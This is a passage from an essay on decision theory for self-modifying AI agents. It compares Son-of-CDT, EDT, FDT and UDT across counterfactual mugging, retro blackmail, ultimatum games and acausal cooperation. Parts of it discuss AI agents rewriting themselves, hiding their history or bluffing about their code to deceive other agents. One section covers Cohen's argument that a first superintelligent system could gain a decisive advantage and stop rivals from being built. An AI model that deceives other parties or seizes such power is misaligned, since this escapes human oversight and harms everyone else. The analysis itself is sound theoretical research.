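Once the agent is in the passenger seat, it can no longer affect the driver's judgement, and it already knows that she stopped. The hitchhiker's problem does not show which of these facts matters, but the counterfactual mugging can separate them.

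### What the agent knew at 7am

Omega examines the agent at 8am in both counterfactual muggings in the table, so the agent's new policy can affect the prediction. The two cases differ only in whether the agent knew at 7am how the coin had landed.

If the CDT agent doesn't know at 7am how the coin landed, it gives each result a probability of one half and finds, as UDT does, that a policy of paying has an expected value of $45. It then modifies itself to pay, and will do so even if it hears at 9am that the coin landed heads. If it already knows at 7am that the coin landed heads, it gives tails zero probability and modifies itself to refuse, whereas a UDT agent pays in both cases.

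It matters when the agent learns the result, not when the coin lands. Oesterheld observes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that committing to pay is still worthwhile long after the toss if one doesn't know the result. A CDT agent that can't rewrite itself until 7am therefore has a reason to avoid learning the result before then. Hearing it at 6:50 would reduce the agent's expected winnings from $45 to $0, so beforehand it would pay up to $45 to delay the news until after 7am. Yudkowsky and Soares object to EDT because an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing transparent boxes. The CDT agent is in a similar position until it adopts its successor.

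The $0 in the table depends on Omega predicting what the agent would have done if it had learned before 7am that the coin had landed *heads*. Suppose Omega instead checks whether the agent as it is at 8am, remembering tails, would hand over $10 if asked. An agent that knew at 7am that the coin had landed tails would install a policy of paying, which can't cost it anything now, and would collect $100. Averaged over both results of the toss, it gets $50. A UDT agent would also average $50, by paying if asked after seeing tails and refusing after seeing heads.

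The other factor is when Omega examines the agent. Suppose the agent doesn't know the result at 7am, but Omega made its model of the agent at 6am. Let *m* be the probability that Omega expects the agent to pay. Nothing the agent installs can change *m*, so refusing is worth $50 × *m*, paying is worth $50 × *m* − $5, and the agent installs a policy of refusing. Oesterheld would commit to paying here, because committing is evidence that Omega expected the agent to pay.

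Son-of-CDT therefore has two cut-offs that UDT lacks. It ignores predictions that its adoption could not have influenced, because a CDT agent scores a policy only by what installing it would cause. It also takes for granted whatever its parent already knew, because the parent scores policies using its beliefs at the time of adoption.

FDT also lacks the causal cut-off, but the published theory is less clear about the other cut-off. The FDT paper doesn't discuss the counterfactual mugging. Its formula implies that the agent should pay if the coin's result is part of *x*, the observation the agent uses to decide which output to set. If the result is already part of *P*, the agent's probabilities, tails has no weight and the agent should refuse.

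Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when the observations in *x* begin. Their general description allows *P*, the agent's model of the world, to be already updated on what the agent has seen, so it isn't clear whether something the agent learned years before the problem began belongs in *x* or in *P*. An FDT agent that puts it in *P* has a cut-off of its own, when *P* was last updated. The natural reading is that *x* contains everything the agent has ever observed, which would make FDT agree with UDT here.

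### Does it matter how the predictor predicts?

So far, only the timing and accuracy of a prediction have mattered. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor makes its prediction, and that CDT gives the right answer in each case.

Neal begins with predictors that could be built today using statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age, grades or place of birth. They would be far from perfect but could still be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, though Neal thinks it is rational to take both.

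Son-of-CDT and FDT no longer disagree when the agent faces such a predictor. She has no model of the agent's decision function, so her forecast doesn't depend on it, just as the lesion doesn't in the smoking lesion problem. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as does Son-of-CDT whenever its adoption doesn't affect the data she uses. UDT's answer is less certain because it depends on whether the theory counts all correlations with the agent's policy or only logical ones.

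Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a person deciding what to do can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation. A simulated choice causes the prediction, so even CDT can recommend taking one box. Oesterheld notes that this kind of argument works only if the simulated person cares about the money the real one receives.

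The same argument can remove Son-of-CDT's causal cut-off. Suppose a predictor scans a CDT agent at 6am and uses the scan to simulate the agent through 7am, when it chooses its successor. Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is in the simulation. If it is, installing a one-boxing policy causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If it is not, installing that policy costs $1,000. The agent should install one-boxing if 1,000,000 × *s* is greater than 1,000 × (1 − *s*), that is, if *s* exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Its successor would then take one box even though the scan came before 7am.

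If Neal is right about what near-perfect prediction requires, the row with the 6am scan shows a real disagreement only when the predictor knows more about the agent's reasoning than statistics can provide, but runs nothing the agent could mistake for itself. That range of cases may be narrow for human beings, whom Neal specifies as the participants in the standard problem, but it is wider for computer programs. Someone who reads a short program may be able to prove, without running it, that it will take one box.

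Simulation gives the twins no causal reason to cooperate, because neither twin's move causes the other's, even if each is unsure which twin it is. Neal compares the prisoner's dilemma and voting to an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, designed to bring in causal intuitions from everyday decisions. He recommends defecting and not voting. On this view, Son-of-CDT is right to defect against its 6am twin, and UDT and FDT are wrong to cooperate. The disagreement over twins therefore does not depend on unusual powers of prediction.

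### Reasoners beyond causal reach

The table would be the same even if the twin from 6am lived on another planet. Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to strangers too far away for any causal contact.

The argument starts from a game that Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people who reason alike must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Cooperating gives each of the other nineteen $2, and defecting gives oneself $5. Each player cares only about their own money, and defecting earns them $5 more whatever the others do. But everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect, so players whose choices are sufficiently alike should cooperate. When Hofstadter tried the game on friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated.

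The universe probably extends far beyond what anyone can observe, and may be infinite. It would then contain a great many civilisations that can never interact with ours. Some would have members who think about such problems much as people here do. Their goals will differ, but some will care about what happens in places they can't reach.

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a region where little suffering remains. This person can either gain 1 more unit of their own goal or create a flourishing society worth 100 units to distant agents with other goals. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may be able to relieve a great deal of suffering at little loss to her own goal. If the two reason alike, the first person's generosity makes hers more likely.

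In the simplest version of the calculation, *n* agents all make the same choice. Each can produce *b* units of value by its own standard, or *B* units for each of *k* members of the group, drawn at random. If they all help others, giving their own goals no special weight, each agent can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *B* = *kB*, so helping is better when *kB* is greater than *b*.

Correlation doesn't have to be perfect if there are enough agents. If one person's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, that person can expect 10 million more cooperators. Oesterheld thinks the argument is therefore much stronger for the universe as a whole than for life on Earth, where there are fewer agents, who can usually cooperate by ordinary causal means.

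The formula assumes that all the help goes to goals that members of the group actually have. If only a fraction *f* of it does, the condition becomes *fkB* > *b*. With one beneficiary and the figures above, helping stops being worthwhile when *f* falls to 1%. Oesterheld accepts that guesses about distant agents' values are speculative, but replies that nobody knows how common their own values are either. Some measures, like making sure that future AI systems reason well about this kind of cooperation, also don't require such knowledge.

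A UDT agent will cooperate if, by its prior, the choices of enough distant agents correlate with its own policy. Whether an FDT agent cooperates depends on why they correlate. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two species could independently arrive at the same decision theory, just as they could both discover arithmetic, and that their choices could then depend on the same function without any common cause. But the choices of strangers may be slightly correlated without depending on a shared function. FDT as published has no rule for agents who are only somewhat alike.

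Son-of-CDT will not cooperate on these grounds. Let *h* be how much distant agents' actions advance the agent's goals, and *c* how much the agent gives up by helping them. Installing a new policy doesn't affect the distant agents, so a policy of helping scores *h* − *c*, which is less than the *h* it would get from not helping. Adopting the policy earlier would make no difference, because the agent could never have affected them. Any agents it builds inherit its way of scoring policies, so none of its descendants will cooperate on these grounds either. They may still help if the original CDT agent cared about strangers' goals for their own sake.

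Oesterheld makes one exception, based on the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits into branches that can no longer affect one another. Versions of the agent in branches that split off after 7am all inherit its 7am policy, so a CDT agent has a causal reason to make them cooperate. This seems unlikely to recover much of what Son-of-CDT gives up, because those versions start with the agent's own goals, and Oesterheld says elsewhere that near-copies with the same goals have little need to compromise.

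How much this matters depends on whether anyone can benefit from such cooperation. When Michael Cohen proposed starting with a CDT agent, he met the objection that this could forfeit most of the value in existence. Cohen agreed that Son-of-CDT would improve causally unreachable places only by accident, but said the same is true of anything anyone does. An agent that rewrites itself changes which algorithm it runs, but not what any algorithm outputs, because that is a mathematical fact and no action can change it.

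Cohen's critic agreed that nobody can change mathematics, but argued that nobody can change the future in a deterministic world either, and people there still have reason not to walk off a cliff. This rebuts the claim that choices can't matter if the facts are already fixed, but it doesn't establish that an agent should imagine a stranger's choice varying with its own. Cohen thinks imagining different effects of an act is much less of a fiction than imagining a different result for a calculation.

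Cohen applies this view consistently and would defect against an exact twin, while admitting that it would be better to be someone who would cooperate. Anyone who agrees has no reason to count the lost cooperation against Son-of-CDT. People who would cooperate with the twin have already accepted that a choice can matter for outcomes it doesn't cause, but they still need to estimate how strongly distant strangers' choices correlate with their own. Oesterheld acknowledges that there is no agreed method for this.

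## Can other agents exploit Son-of-CDT?

A Son-of-CDT agent treats as fixed anything that adopting Son-of-CDT could not have affected. In Newcomb's problem, this costs the agent money, but nobody else gains. When another agent wants something from a Son-of-CDT agent, however, it may be able to exploit this behavior to get what it wants.

Soares and Fallenstein begin with an ordinary case of blackmail. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. An honest researcher obtains its source code and can use it to predict perfectly what the agent will do. She has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying her $100 million. She hates risk, so she will release the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay.

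Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. She would not have released it against an agent that was sure to refuse. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before she takes its code will make itself refuse, because the rewrite changes what she will read. Son-of-CDT is safe from this blackmailer if the agent adopts it before she takes the code.

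### Retro blackmail

In the version that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original code. The agent gets a chance to rewrite itself after she obtains this code but before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows about this chance, so she uses the original code to predict what the agent will become.

Let *p* be the probability that the program she is studying would make itself refuse. The agent's own rewrite can't affect that program, so a CDT agent holds *p* fixed:

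- Install refusal: (1 − *p*) × (−$150 million)
- Decline the change: (1 − *p*) × (−$100 million)

Unless *p* is exactly 1, the agent expects the protective change to lose $50 million × (1 − *p*), so it declines. The program the researcher has does the same calculation and also declines. She sees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

The agent might even pay to avoid the change. If the agent is certain that the researcher's program would decline, *p* is 0, and it expects her to release the virus whatever it does. With the change it would lose $150 million. If it pays $49 million to prevent the change and then gives in to the demand, it loses $149 million, $1 million less. Soares and Fallenstein give the $49 million figure in a footnote and point out that it depends on *p*. At *p* = 0.5, the agent would pay no more than $25 million.

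A UDT agent treats the researcher's forecast as depending on its policy. If its policy is to install refusal, the program she studies also installs refusal, so she never releases the virus and the agent loses nothing. Not installing refusal would cost the agent $100 million, so it installs refusal.

A CDT agent can't escape by thinking about the problem sooner. It would decline the change even if the researcher had not yet obtained its original code. Suppose the developers archive the code at 6am, the agent can rewrite itself at 7am, and a thief copies the archive at noon. The theft is still to come at 7am, but no rewrite will alter what is in the archive. (The agent could delete the archive or hire a guard for it, and CDT would recommend either if it were cheap enough.)

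Soares and Fallenstein add that choosing a whole policy in advance is not enough. A version of CDT that does this refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in the retro case, because it counts only what its policy would cause from the agent's creation onwards. The updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe would presumably refuse, since in their graph the agent's rule is upstream of every prediction.

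### If the blackmailer can see the new code

The argument assumes that the researcher acts only on the agent's old code. If she will also read the code the agent is currently running, installing a policy of refusal causes her not to release the virus. A CDT agent would then install that policy, and would pay almost $100 million to be able to do so.

The agent may be unsure whether she will check the current code before deciding. Let *v* be its probability that she will, and suppose the old program would decline the change. Installing refusal is worth (1 − *v*) × (−$150 million) and declining is worth −$100 million, so the agent installs refusal if *v* is greater than one third.

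Checking the agent's code would take the researcher little effort and could save her from a $150 million mistake, but if the agent expects her to check, it will make sure she finds a program that refuses to pay. She does better if the agent believes she won't check. An agent that has installed refusal also has reason to send her its new code, because if she reads it and releases the virus anyway, she loses $150 million and gets nothing. Retro blackmail therefore works only for a blackmailer who can't learn about the new code or has bound herself to ignore it.

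How she makes her prediction also matters. If she runs the old code as a simulation, the agent may not know whether it is the simulated version, just as in Newcomb's problem. Installing refusal would save the real agent $100 million if done inside the simulation, but would cost $50 million if done in reality when the virus is coming. A CDT agent that cares about the real agent's money should therefore install refusal if its probability of being simulated is above one third, and a single simulation might well make that probability one half. But as one defender of the argument has pointed out, the blackmailer can check which decision theory the code follows without running it.

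### The last cent

In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), Yudkowsky discusses a one-shot game in which an opponent could profit by ignoring what an agent has become. A proposer offers to split $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

A CDT responder accepts $1 because it is more than nothing. An LDT responder considers that the proposer may have predicted its replies before choosing an offer. Against a CDT proposer, it does best with a policy of rejecting anything below $9. The proposer predicts that every lower offer will fail, so it offers $9 and keeps $1. If they can divide the money into cents, the responder can demand $9.99. When the roles are reversed, an LDT proposer offers the CDT responder the smallest amount possible, and the responder accepts.

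In the 2018 discussion with Michael Cohen, Yudkowsky argued that the CDT agent's successor will do no better than the agent itself. If the LDT responder were going to read the successor's code and lower its demand, the agent would install a successor that never offers more than $5, and the problem would disappear. But Yudkowsky says the agent will predict that the responder ignores the change and demands $9.99 from any successor. A successor that refuses would then get nothing and one that complies would get a cent, so the agent installs one that complies. The responder holds out for $9.99 because it has simulated the agent's choice in advance and knows the agent will do this.

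Wei Dai made a similar argument with higher stakes in an earlier online exchange. A sceptic had asked whether it was so bad for an AI system to treat everything before its rewrite as unchangeable. Dai imagined an alien AI that modifies itself so that if it ever meets an AI descended from a CDT agent, it will start a war unless it receives 99% of the other's resources, even if the war destroys them both. Keeping 1% is better than keeping nothing, so the descendant hands over the 99%. If the alien committed itself before any signal could have reached it, the CDT agent's choice of successor would have made no difference.

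The sceptic replied that an alien could threaten a UDT agent's descendants in the same way, and hoped that they too would hand over the resources if war was provably worse. Dai answered that the alien is certain to gain by threatening a CDT descendant but might not gain by threatening a UDT descendant, because the UDT descendant takes into account the link between its own decision and the alien's prediction of it. Dai was unsure of this, since nobody had fully specified UDT.

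Suppose giving in leaves a UDT agent with 1% of its resources, while refusing leaves it with everything if the refusal deters the threat and nothing if it doesn't. A policy of refusing is then better as long as it has more than a 1% chance of deterring the alien. If the alien would have made the threat whatever it predicted, the UDT agent should give in too.

### Does the advantage run only one way?

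Like LDT agents, CDT agents can hold out. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. One of them changes its own goals so that it would find any share below 80% terrible, and the other will then probably let it have $80. A CDT agent would make this change if the other party was going to see it in time. But if both agents make the change, they will get nothing.

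Two LDT agents face the same difficulty. Yudkowsky concedes that their ultimatum game could become a contest to commit first, and that nobody has derived a solution from the theory. He informally suggests that a responder who considers $5 fair should accept a lower offer *q* with probability (5/(10 − *q*))<sup>1.01</sup>. An offer of $4 then succeeds about 83% of the time and earns the proposer slightly less than $5 on average. The proposer therefore gains nothing by offering less than $5, and players who disagree slightly about what is fair still usually reach a deal.

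Yudkowsky has a similar answer to a robot programmed to reject any offer below $9. If somebody designed the robot to extract money, the proposer should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. The robot then averages no more than $4.95, so its designer would have done better to ask for $5. This reasoning doesn't apply to natural features of the world, so a farmer shouldn't abandon a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

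Son-of-CDT can use the 55% rule too. A CDT agent will install the rule if it expects robot designers to read its successor's code before they start building. If the robot already exists, or its designers looked only at the CDT agent's original code, the agent has no causal reason to offer anything other than $9.

CDT also doesn't always recommend a low offer. In the experiments Yudkowsky cites, people accepted $5 about 96% of the time, $4 about 79% of the time and $1 only 20% of the time. A proposer facing them would average $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $1.80 by offering $1, so a CDT agent that knew these figures would offer half.

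CDT can even outscore LDT. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* describes a case of Dai's in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against each other. A lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperators get 2 each, mutual defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. The CDT agent defects in all 99 of its games and scores 297. Each LDT agent scores 196, because it cooperates in every game on the grounds that if it defected, the other LDT agents would too.

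Arbital notes that the comparison is not quite fair, since the CDT agent has 99 LDT opponents and each LDT agent has only 98. The result also holds only if the LDT agents can't tell the CDT agent from one another. If they could, they would defect against the CDT agent, which would get 99 while they got 197 each. The outcomes of both this tournament and the ultimatum game depend on how much the players know about one another.

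### Who counts as offspring?

Cohen's main objection is that an LDT agent can't single out the offspring of CDT agents. A CDT agent can bring other agents into existence in all sorts of ways, and its successor may run on a different computer a long time later. Cohen considers three ways in which a responder might decide whom to treat badly:

- It might pick on every agent whose creation an earlier CDT agent could have influenced. Some people follow CDT, so this would include every AI system that anyone builds from now on.
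- It might pick on later agents whose goals resemble those of an earlier CDT agent. This would include any AI system with human-like goals.
- It might pick on agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, on agents that those agents made on purpose, and so on. Some AI researchers follow CDT, used to follow it or had parents who did, so the systems they help to build would again be included.

If any of these is right, designers gain nothing by giving their system a different decision theory, because opponents will exploit it anyway. Cohen doubts that capable agents exploit everyone. If they don't exploit some of the agents that a CDT agent could create, the CDT agent will create one of those.

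Yudkowsky's reply that Son-of-CDT is a definite algorithm doesn't fully answer this objection. If responders decide how to treat a program by reading it, a CDT agent can install an exact copy of a program they treat well. To keep exploiting the agent, responders would have to treat the copy worse than the original, though the two differ only in where they came from.

But the responder doesn't need a definition of offspring. It can look at the CDT agent's code and work out what the agent would install if it expected an unchangeable demand for $9.99. If the agent would install a program that gives in, the responder fixes its demand and ignores what happens later. It can apply this test to any agent, and a UDT agent whose policy is to refuse will pass. Knowing that the engineer's parents followed CDT is very little evidence about whether the engineer's program will give in.

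This version of the strategy is more demanding than Yudkowsky's brief description suggests. The responder must forecast in detail what one particular agent will build, perhaps years ahead. It must also keep to its demand even if the forecast is wrong, in which case it gets nothing.

The same distinction bears on Cohen's second objection, that a problem is unfair if responders exploit Son-of-CDT because of its parentage. If responders do discriminate by parentage, Cohen is right, and defenders of FDT can't hold the result against Son-of-CDT, because they set unfair problems aside. A responder that predicts whether holding out will work is responding to behavior, including what the original agent would install, so that problem is fair. Cohen treats this objection as secondary, being sceptical of research that ignores unfair problems.

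A reader of the blackmail argument similarly suggested that simulating an agent's earlier self is cheating. The reply was that the blackmailer doesn't force the agent to do anything. The agent turns down the protection because it calculates that it is already too late, though its critics think it isn't.

### Hiding the past

Linda Linsefors, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that the LDT agent has to know the successor's history. The successor could pretend it had always followed something like LDT, or leave the LDT agent unsure. Hiding evidence has ordinary causal effects, so a CDT agent will do it whenever it expects to benefit.

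Trying to exploit a CDT agent's successor could be profitable even with a small chance of recognising it. Suppose LDT agents accept $5 from one another, but a responder insists on some larger amount *m* if it recognises the successor, which happens with probability *d*. A successor that offers *m* always keeps 10 − *m*. One that offers $5 keeps $5 if it is not recognised and nothing if it is, for an average of 5 × (1 − *d*). Offering *m* is therefore better only if *m* is less than 5 + 5*d*.

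A responder that is right half the time can therefore demand at most about $7.50. To get $9.99, it must recognise more than 99.8% of successors. The more an opponent demands, the less the successor loses by bluffing, so extreme demands require near certainty about where a program came from. Dai's alien is in a similar position. If a successful bluff would save everything and a failed one would lead to war, a descendant should bluff unless the alien has more than a 99% chance of seeing through it.

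### Proving one's code to a stranger

For a threat to work, the victim must also believe that refusing will bring harm and paying will prevent it, as *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* observes. Dai's alien was supposed to make its threat believable by proving what code it runs, and the sceptic asked how the alien could prove this.

The sceptic could think of only one way for the alien to prove that it has committed itself. The victim lends the alien a secure device, which records the alien rewriting itself, and then takes the device back and checks the record. But this gives the victim advance notice, so it can rewrite itself to refuse threats before lending the device. A CDT agent has a causal reason to do this because the alien has not committed itself yet.

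Dai replied that the alien might not have to cooperate in any proof. A powerful enough AI could perhaps work out the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, then simulate history up to the alien's creation and read its code. Others objected that the simulation would contain many places consistent with the AI's observations without showing which one it was in, and that quantum events appear to be truly random. Dai accepted that the argument assumes a universe where superintelligent systems naturally have enough evidence to infer one another's code, which Dai considered quite plausible but by no means certain.

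If Dai is right, the successor's past also becomes harder to hide, because the alien could reconstruct it by the same means. If the objectors are right, each side has to rely on evidence the other can manipulate.

Computer security offers partial solutions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which a protected area of a processor proves that it is running a specific piece of code. This convinces only someone who knows what that code is. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret program has some property without revealing the program, but it doesn't show that the other agent is running it. One remedy is to have a language model inspect the secret code inside the protected area, then publish a score tied to a digital fingerprint of the code.

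An extortionist willing to reveal the relevant code could use attestation to make a threat credible, at least to someone who trusts the hardware. Civilisations that have never met are unlikely to trust the same hardware. Attestation also shows what a program is but not who wrote it, which Yudkowsky's responder needs to know. It could be more useful to a potential victim, as a way to show a blackmailer that the victim now refuses to pay.

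Code can also change after someone has inspected it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists this, along with code that nobody can fully inspect, among the obstacles to agents committing themselves by showing each other their programs. A blackmailer who relies on an old copy has to predict every later change to the agent's code, including changes that depend on what the agent has learned since.

### Getting there first

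Cohen also argues that if the first superintelligent system is a CDT agent with no built-in limits, it can gain a decisive advantage and then stop anyone from building a rival. This reply doesn't depend on what anyone can prove. Even a limited system would have to prevent rivals to count as a success by Cohen's standard. Cohen admitted that resting the case for CDT on this point alone would concede a good deal to the other side.

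The reply is weaker against retro blackmail than against the ultimatum. The researcher is a human who has the original code from the start, so she could make her threat before the agent has secured anything. Preventing rivals on Earth also does nothing about those that arose elsewhere. The sceptic in the earlier exchange also expected the first superintelligent system to win, and Dai answered that the danger came from meeting alien systems later. The danger then depends on whether the aliens can predict from far away what humans will build, and whether they can make their own commitments believable when they arrive.

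### Leaving the choice to the agent

Cohen concludes that designers should build a CDT agent and let it write its own successor. If the agent's code matters only through the acts it produces, a CDT agent is the best choice. If the code matters in other ways, the agent can find out what they are and install whatever program makes the best use of its hardware and energy. Cohen adds that nobody has fully defined an FDT agent, and expects an aligned FDT agent to do no better than the CDT agent, except before the CDT agent has replaced itself.

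Soares and Fallenstein reject this kind of delegation because a CDT agent doesn't recognise its exposure to retro blackmail as a flaw. Even if it becomes very good at choosing successors, it may still turn down the change that would have deterred the blackmailer.

Cohen's proposal has a problem even on causal grounds. Designers choose what to write before the original source code exists, so their choice causes what a blackmailer later finds in it. If they expect retro blackmail, they lose $100 million by writing a CDT agent and nothing by writing an agent that refuses and will go on refusing. A designer who follows CDT should therefore not leave this decision to a CDT agent. The period before the agent replaces itself may be very short, but anyone who keeps a copy of the code from that period can use it for years.

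Instructing the agent never to pay blackmailers would not be enough. If it still used CDT to decide whether to rewrite itself, it would normally delete the instruction, just as it would remove a patch to its move in the prisoner's dilemma. The designers would have to make the instruction govern rewrites as well, which would bring them closer to specifying a successor themselves.

Yudkowsky nonetheless thinks that designers could plausibly use a CDT agent safely for a first, limited task. The agent would have to consider only things close to it in space, time and probability, lack general superintelligence, and be unable to modify itself freely. He would still want its designers to understand LDT, so that they know which restrictions keep them safe. In his analogy, a programmer who chooses a simple sorting method because it is easier to debug is more trustworthy if they also understand the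 more complicated one.

Dai has suggested a different kind of delegation, in which the AI system treats decision theory as an open philosophical question instead of ranking successors by the theory it already has. The system might then recognise something as a flaw even if it isn't one by CDT's standards. Dai also sees a serious risk that the system would do the philosophy badly. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he distrusted any plan to have an AI solve a philosophical problem that its makers didn't know how to solve.

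For blackmailers on Earth, the choice between these proposals depends mostly on whether anyone can obtain the original code, predict from it what the agent will become, and then ignore what the successor shows them. If nobody can, Cohen's plan has little downside. If somebody can, a causal decision theorist and a follower of UDT should both want refusal in the code from the beginning. The two disagree about an alien that formed its policy by predicting the designers before they wrote any code. A causal decision theorist will say that it is too late for any design to influence that alien, while a follower of UDT will say that the design still matters because the alien's prediction depends on it.

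## Are there other fixed points, and can an agent move between them?

Like CDT agents, agents that follow EDT or TDT would replace their theory with a successor if they could do so early enough. These successors differ from Son-of-CDT and from each other.

### A letter about termites

EDT's need for a successor is clearest in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, after the logical "exclusive or". An agent has heard a rumor that its house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true. She also predicts whether the agent would pay her $1,000 if it received a certain letter. She sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

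- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay.

The letter explains all this and asks for the money. If the predictor never makes a mistake, there are four possible outcomes:

| Agent's policy | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

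Once an EDT agent has the letter, it reasons that if it pays, the house has no termites and it loses only $1,000, and that if it refuses, the house has termites and it loses $1,000,000. So it pays, although paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

Before any letter arrives, the same agent sees things differently. Let *p* be its probability that the house has termites. At this stage its policy tells it nothing about the termites, so *p* is the same whichever policy it adopts:

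- Pay: −$1,000,000 × *p* − $1,000 × (1 − *p*)
- Refuse: −$1,000,000 × *p*

Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − *p*). If *p* is one half, the agent would pay up to $500 for a successor that refuses, before the letter arrives. After it arrives, the agent would pay up to $999,000 to avoid becoming that successor, because it would treat the change as proof of termites.

Soares and Fallenstein's original version has higher stakes. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market will lose $150 million if a scandal forces a chief executive to resign, which it considers 0.4% likely. A researcher sends a message on the same terms as the predictor's letter, but asks for $100 million. An agent that would pay can expect to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while one that would refuse can expect to lose $0.6 million. Before any message comes, an EDT agent should therefore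 be willing to spend up to $99.6 million to make itself refuse.

Two standard defenses of EDT don't help here. Ellery Eells's "tickle defense" is that an agent can often detect the inclination behind a misleading correlation. A smoker who already knows she craves cigarettes, for instance, learns nothing more about her health from lighting one. But the letter connects the termites with the payment itself, so an EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. Under Richard Jeffrey's "ratification", an agent should choose only an act that still looks best assuming it has decided on that act. An EDT agent that has decided to pay still prefers paying. Yudkowsky and Soares say it will refuse only if it is already certain that it won't pay, in which case it can't consider paying.

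Defenders of EDT have another reply if the predictor works by simulating the agent reading the letter. The simulated agent reads the letter whether or not there are termites, so reading it may rule nothing out. An agent that reasons this way returns to the calculation it made before the letter came, and refuses to pay. But this result depends on how the agent assigns probabilities to being the simulation or the original, and some methods still lead EDT to pay.

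CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay without any rewrite, but for different reasons. A CDT agent holds the probability of termites fixed because paying can't affect them. For an FDT agent, the output of its decision function affects whether the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites. Suppose each agent has received the letter and found termites, and is asked what would have happened if it had paid. The CDT agent will answer that it would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent will answer that the letter would never have come.

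Meacham discusses another case, from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which only the EDT agent has a reason to change. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet.

If the agent hears that it will win, a bet on the Red Sox pays more than one on the Yankees, and if it hears that it will lose, a bet on the Red Sox loses less. An EDT agent therefore backs the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT agent that can rewrite itself before the first announcement will adopt a policy of backing the Yankees.

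### The rule that an EDT agent installs

A CDT agent scores a policy by what installing it would cause. An EDT agent instead asks what it should expect, given that it installs the policy:

EEU<sub>t</sub>(π) = Σ<sub>o</sub> P<sub>t</sub>(*o* | π) × U(*o*)

P<sub>t</sub>(*o* | π) is the probability the agent assigns at time *t* to outcome *o*, given that it installs π. The successor with the highest score is called Son-of-EDT, by analogy with Son-of-CDT.

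Son-of-CDT and Son-of-EDT differ when a predictor has made her prediction but the agent hasn't yet learned what is in the boxes. Suppose Newcomb's predictor scanned the agent at 6am, and the agent rewrites itself at 7am, while box B is still closed. A CDT agent rewrites itself to two-box because the scan is in the past. An EDT agent treats rewriting itself to one-box as strong evidence that the predictor expected it to one-box. It therefore expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so Son-of-EDT takes one box. An EDT agent that can bind itself also gets the million in Meacham's case, where the predictor acts before the agent is born.

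Once an EDT agent knows what is in the box, it loses this advantage. If it has seen the million before 7am, installing one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and installing two-boxing is worth $1,001,000, so its successor takes both boxes. Meacham considers an agent whose first beliefs include the contents of the boxes. Binding can't help this agent, because it has always known them. Meacham argues that this case doesn't strengthen the complaint that EDT agents end up poor, because the agent never expected one-boxing to make it rich.

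Son-of-EDT can also preserve EDT's mistakes about correlation. For example, an agent might expect to need a $1,000 check-up if it chooses $100 over $1, because it thinks only a cosmic ray could make it choose the $100. If it reasons the same way about installing a policy for that choice, it values "take $100" at −$900 and "take $1" at $1, so it installs the worse policy. Its successor does not want to correct the mistake. An agent that scored policies by causal or logical dependence would take the $100.

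### Why TDT leads to updatelessness

TDT handles early scans and twins, but it updates on what it observes, so the counterfactual mugging gives a TDT agent a reason to change its decision theory.

Yudkowsky listed the problem in 2009 among those he couldn't solve. He saw that an agent expecting many such problems would rewrite itself to pay. He wanted a rule under which the agent would pay without rewriting itself, by deciding as if it didn't know how the coin had landed. He had no general theory that produced such a rule.

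Dai proposed UDT later that year in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, using the counterfactual mugging as the first example. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems. UDT solves it by never updating the probabilities it uses to score policies.

A TDT agent that merely rewrote itself would not quite become a UDT agent. Its successor, Son-of-TDT, would score policies by logical dependence, using the beliefs the agent held when it rewrote itself. If the agent didn't yet know the result of the coin toss, it would install a policy of paying. If it already knew that the coin had landed heads, paying would look like a pure loss and it would install a policy of refusing, whereas a UDT agent would pay in either case.

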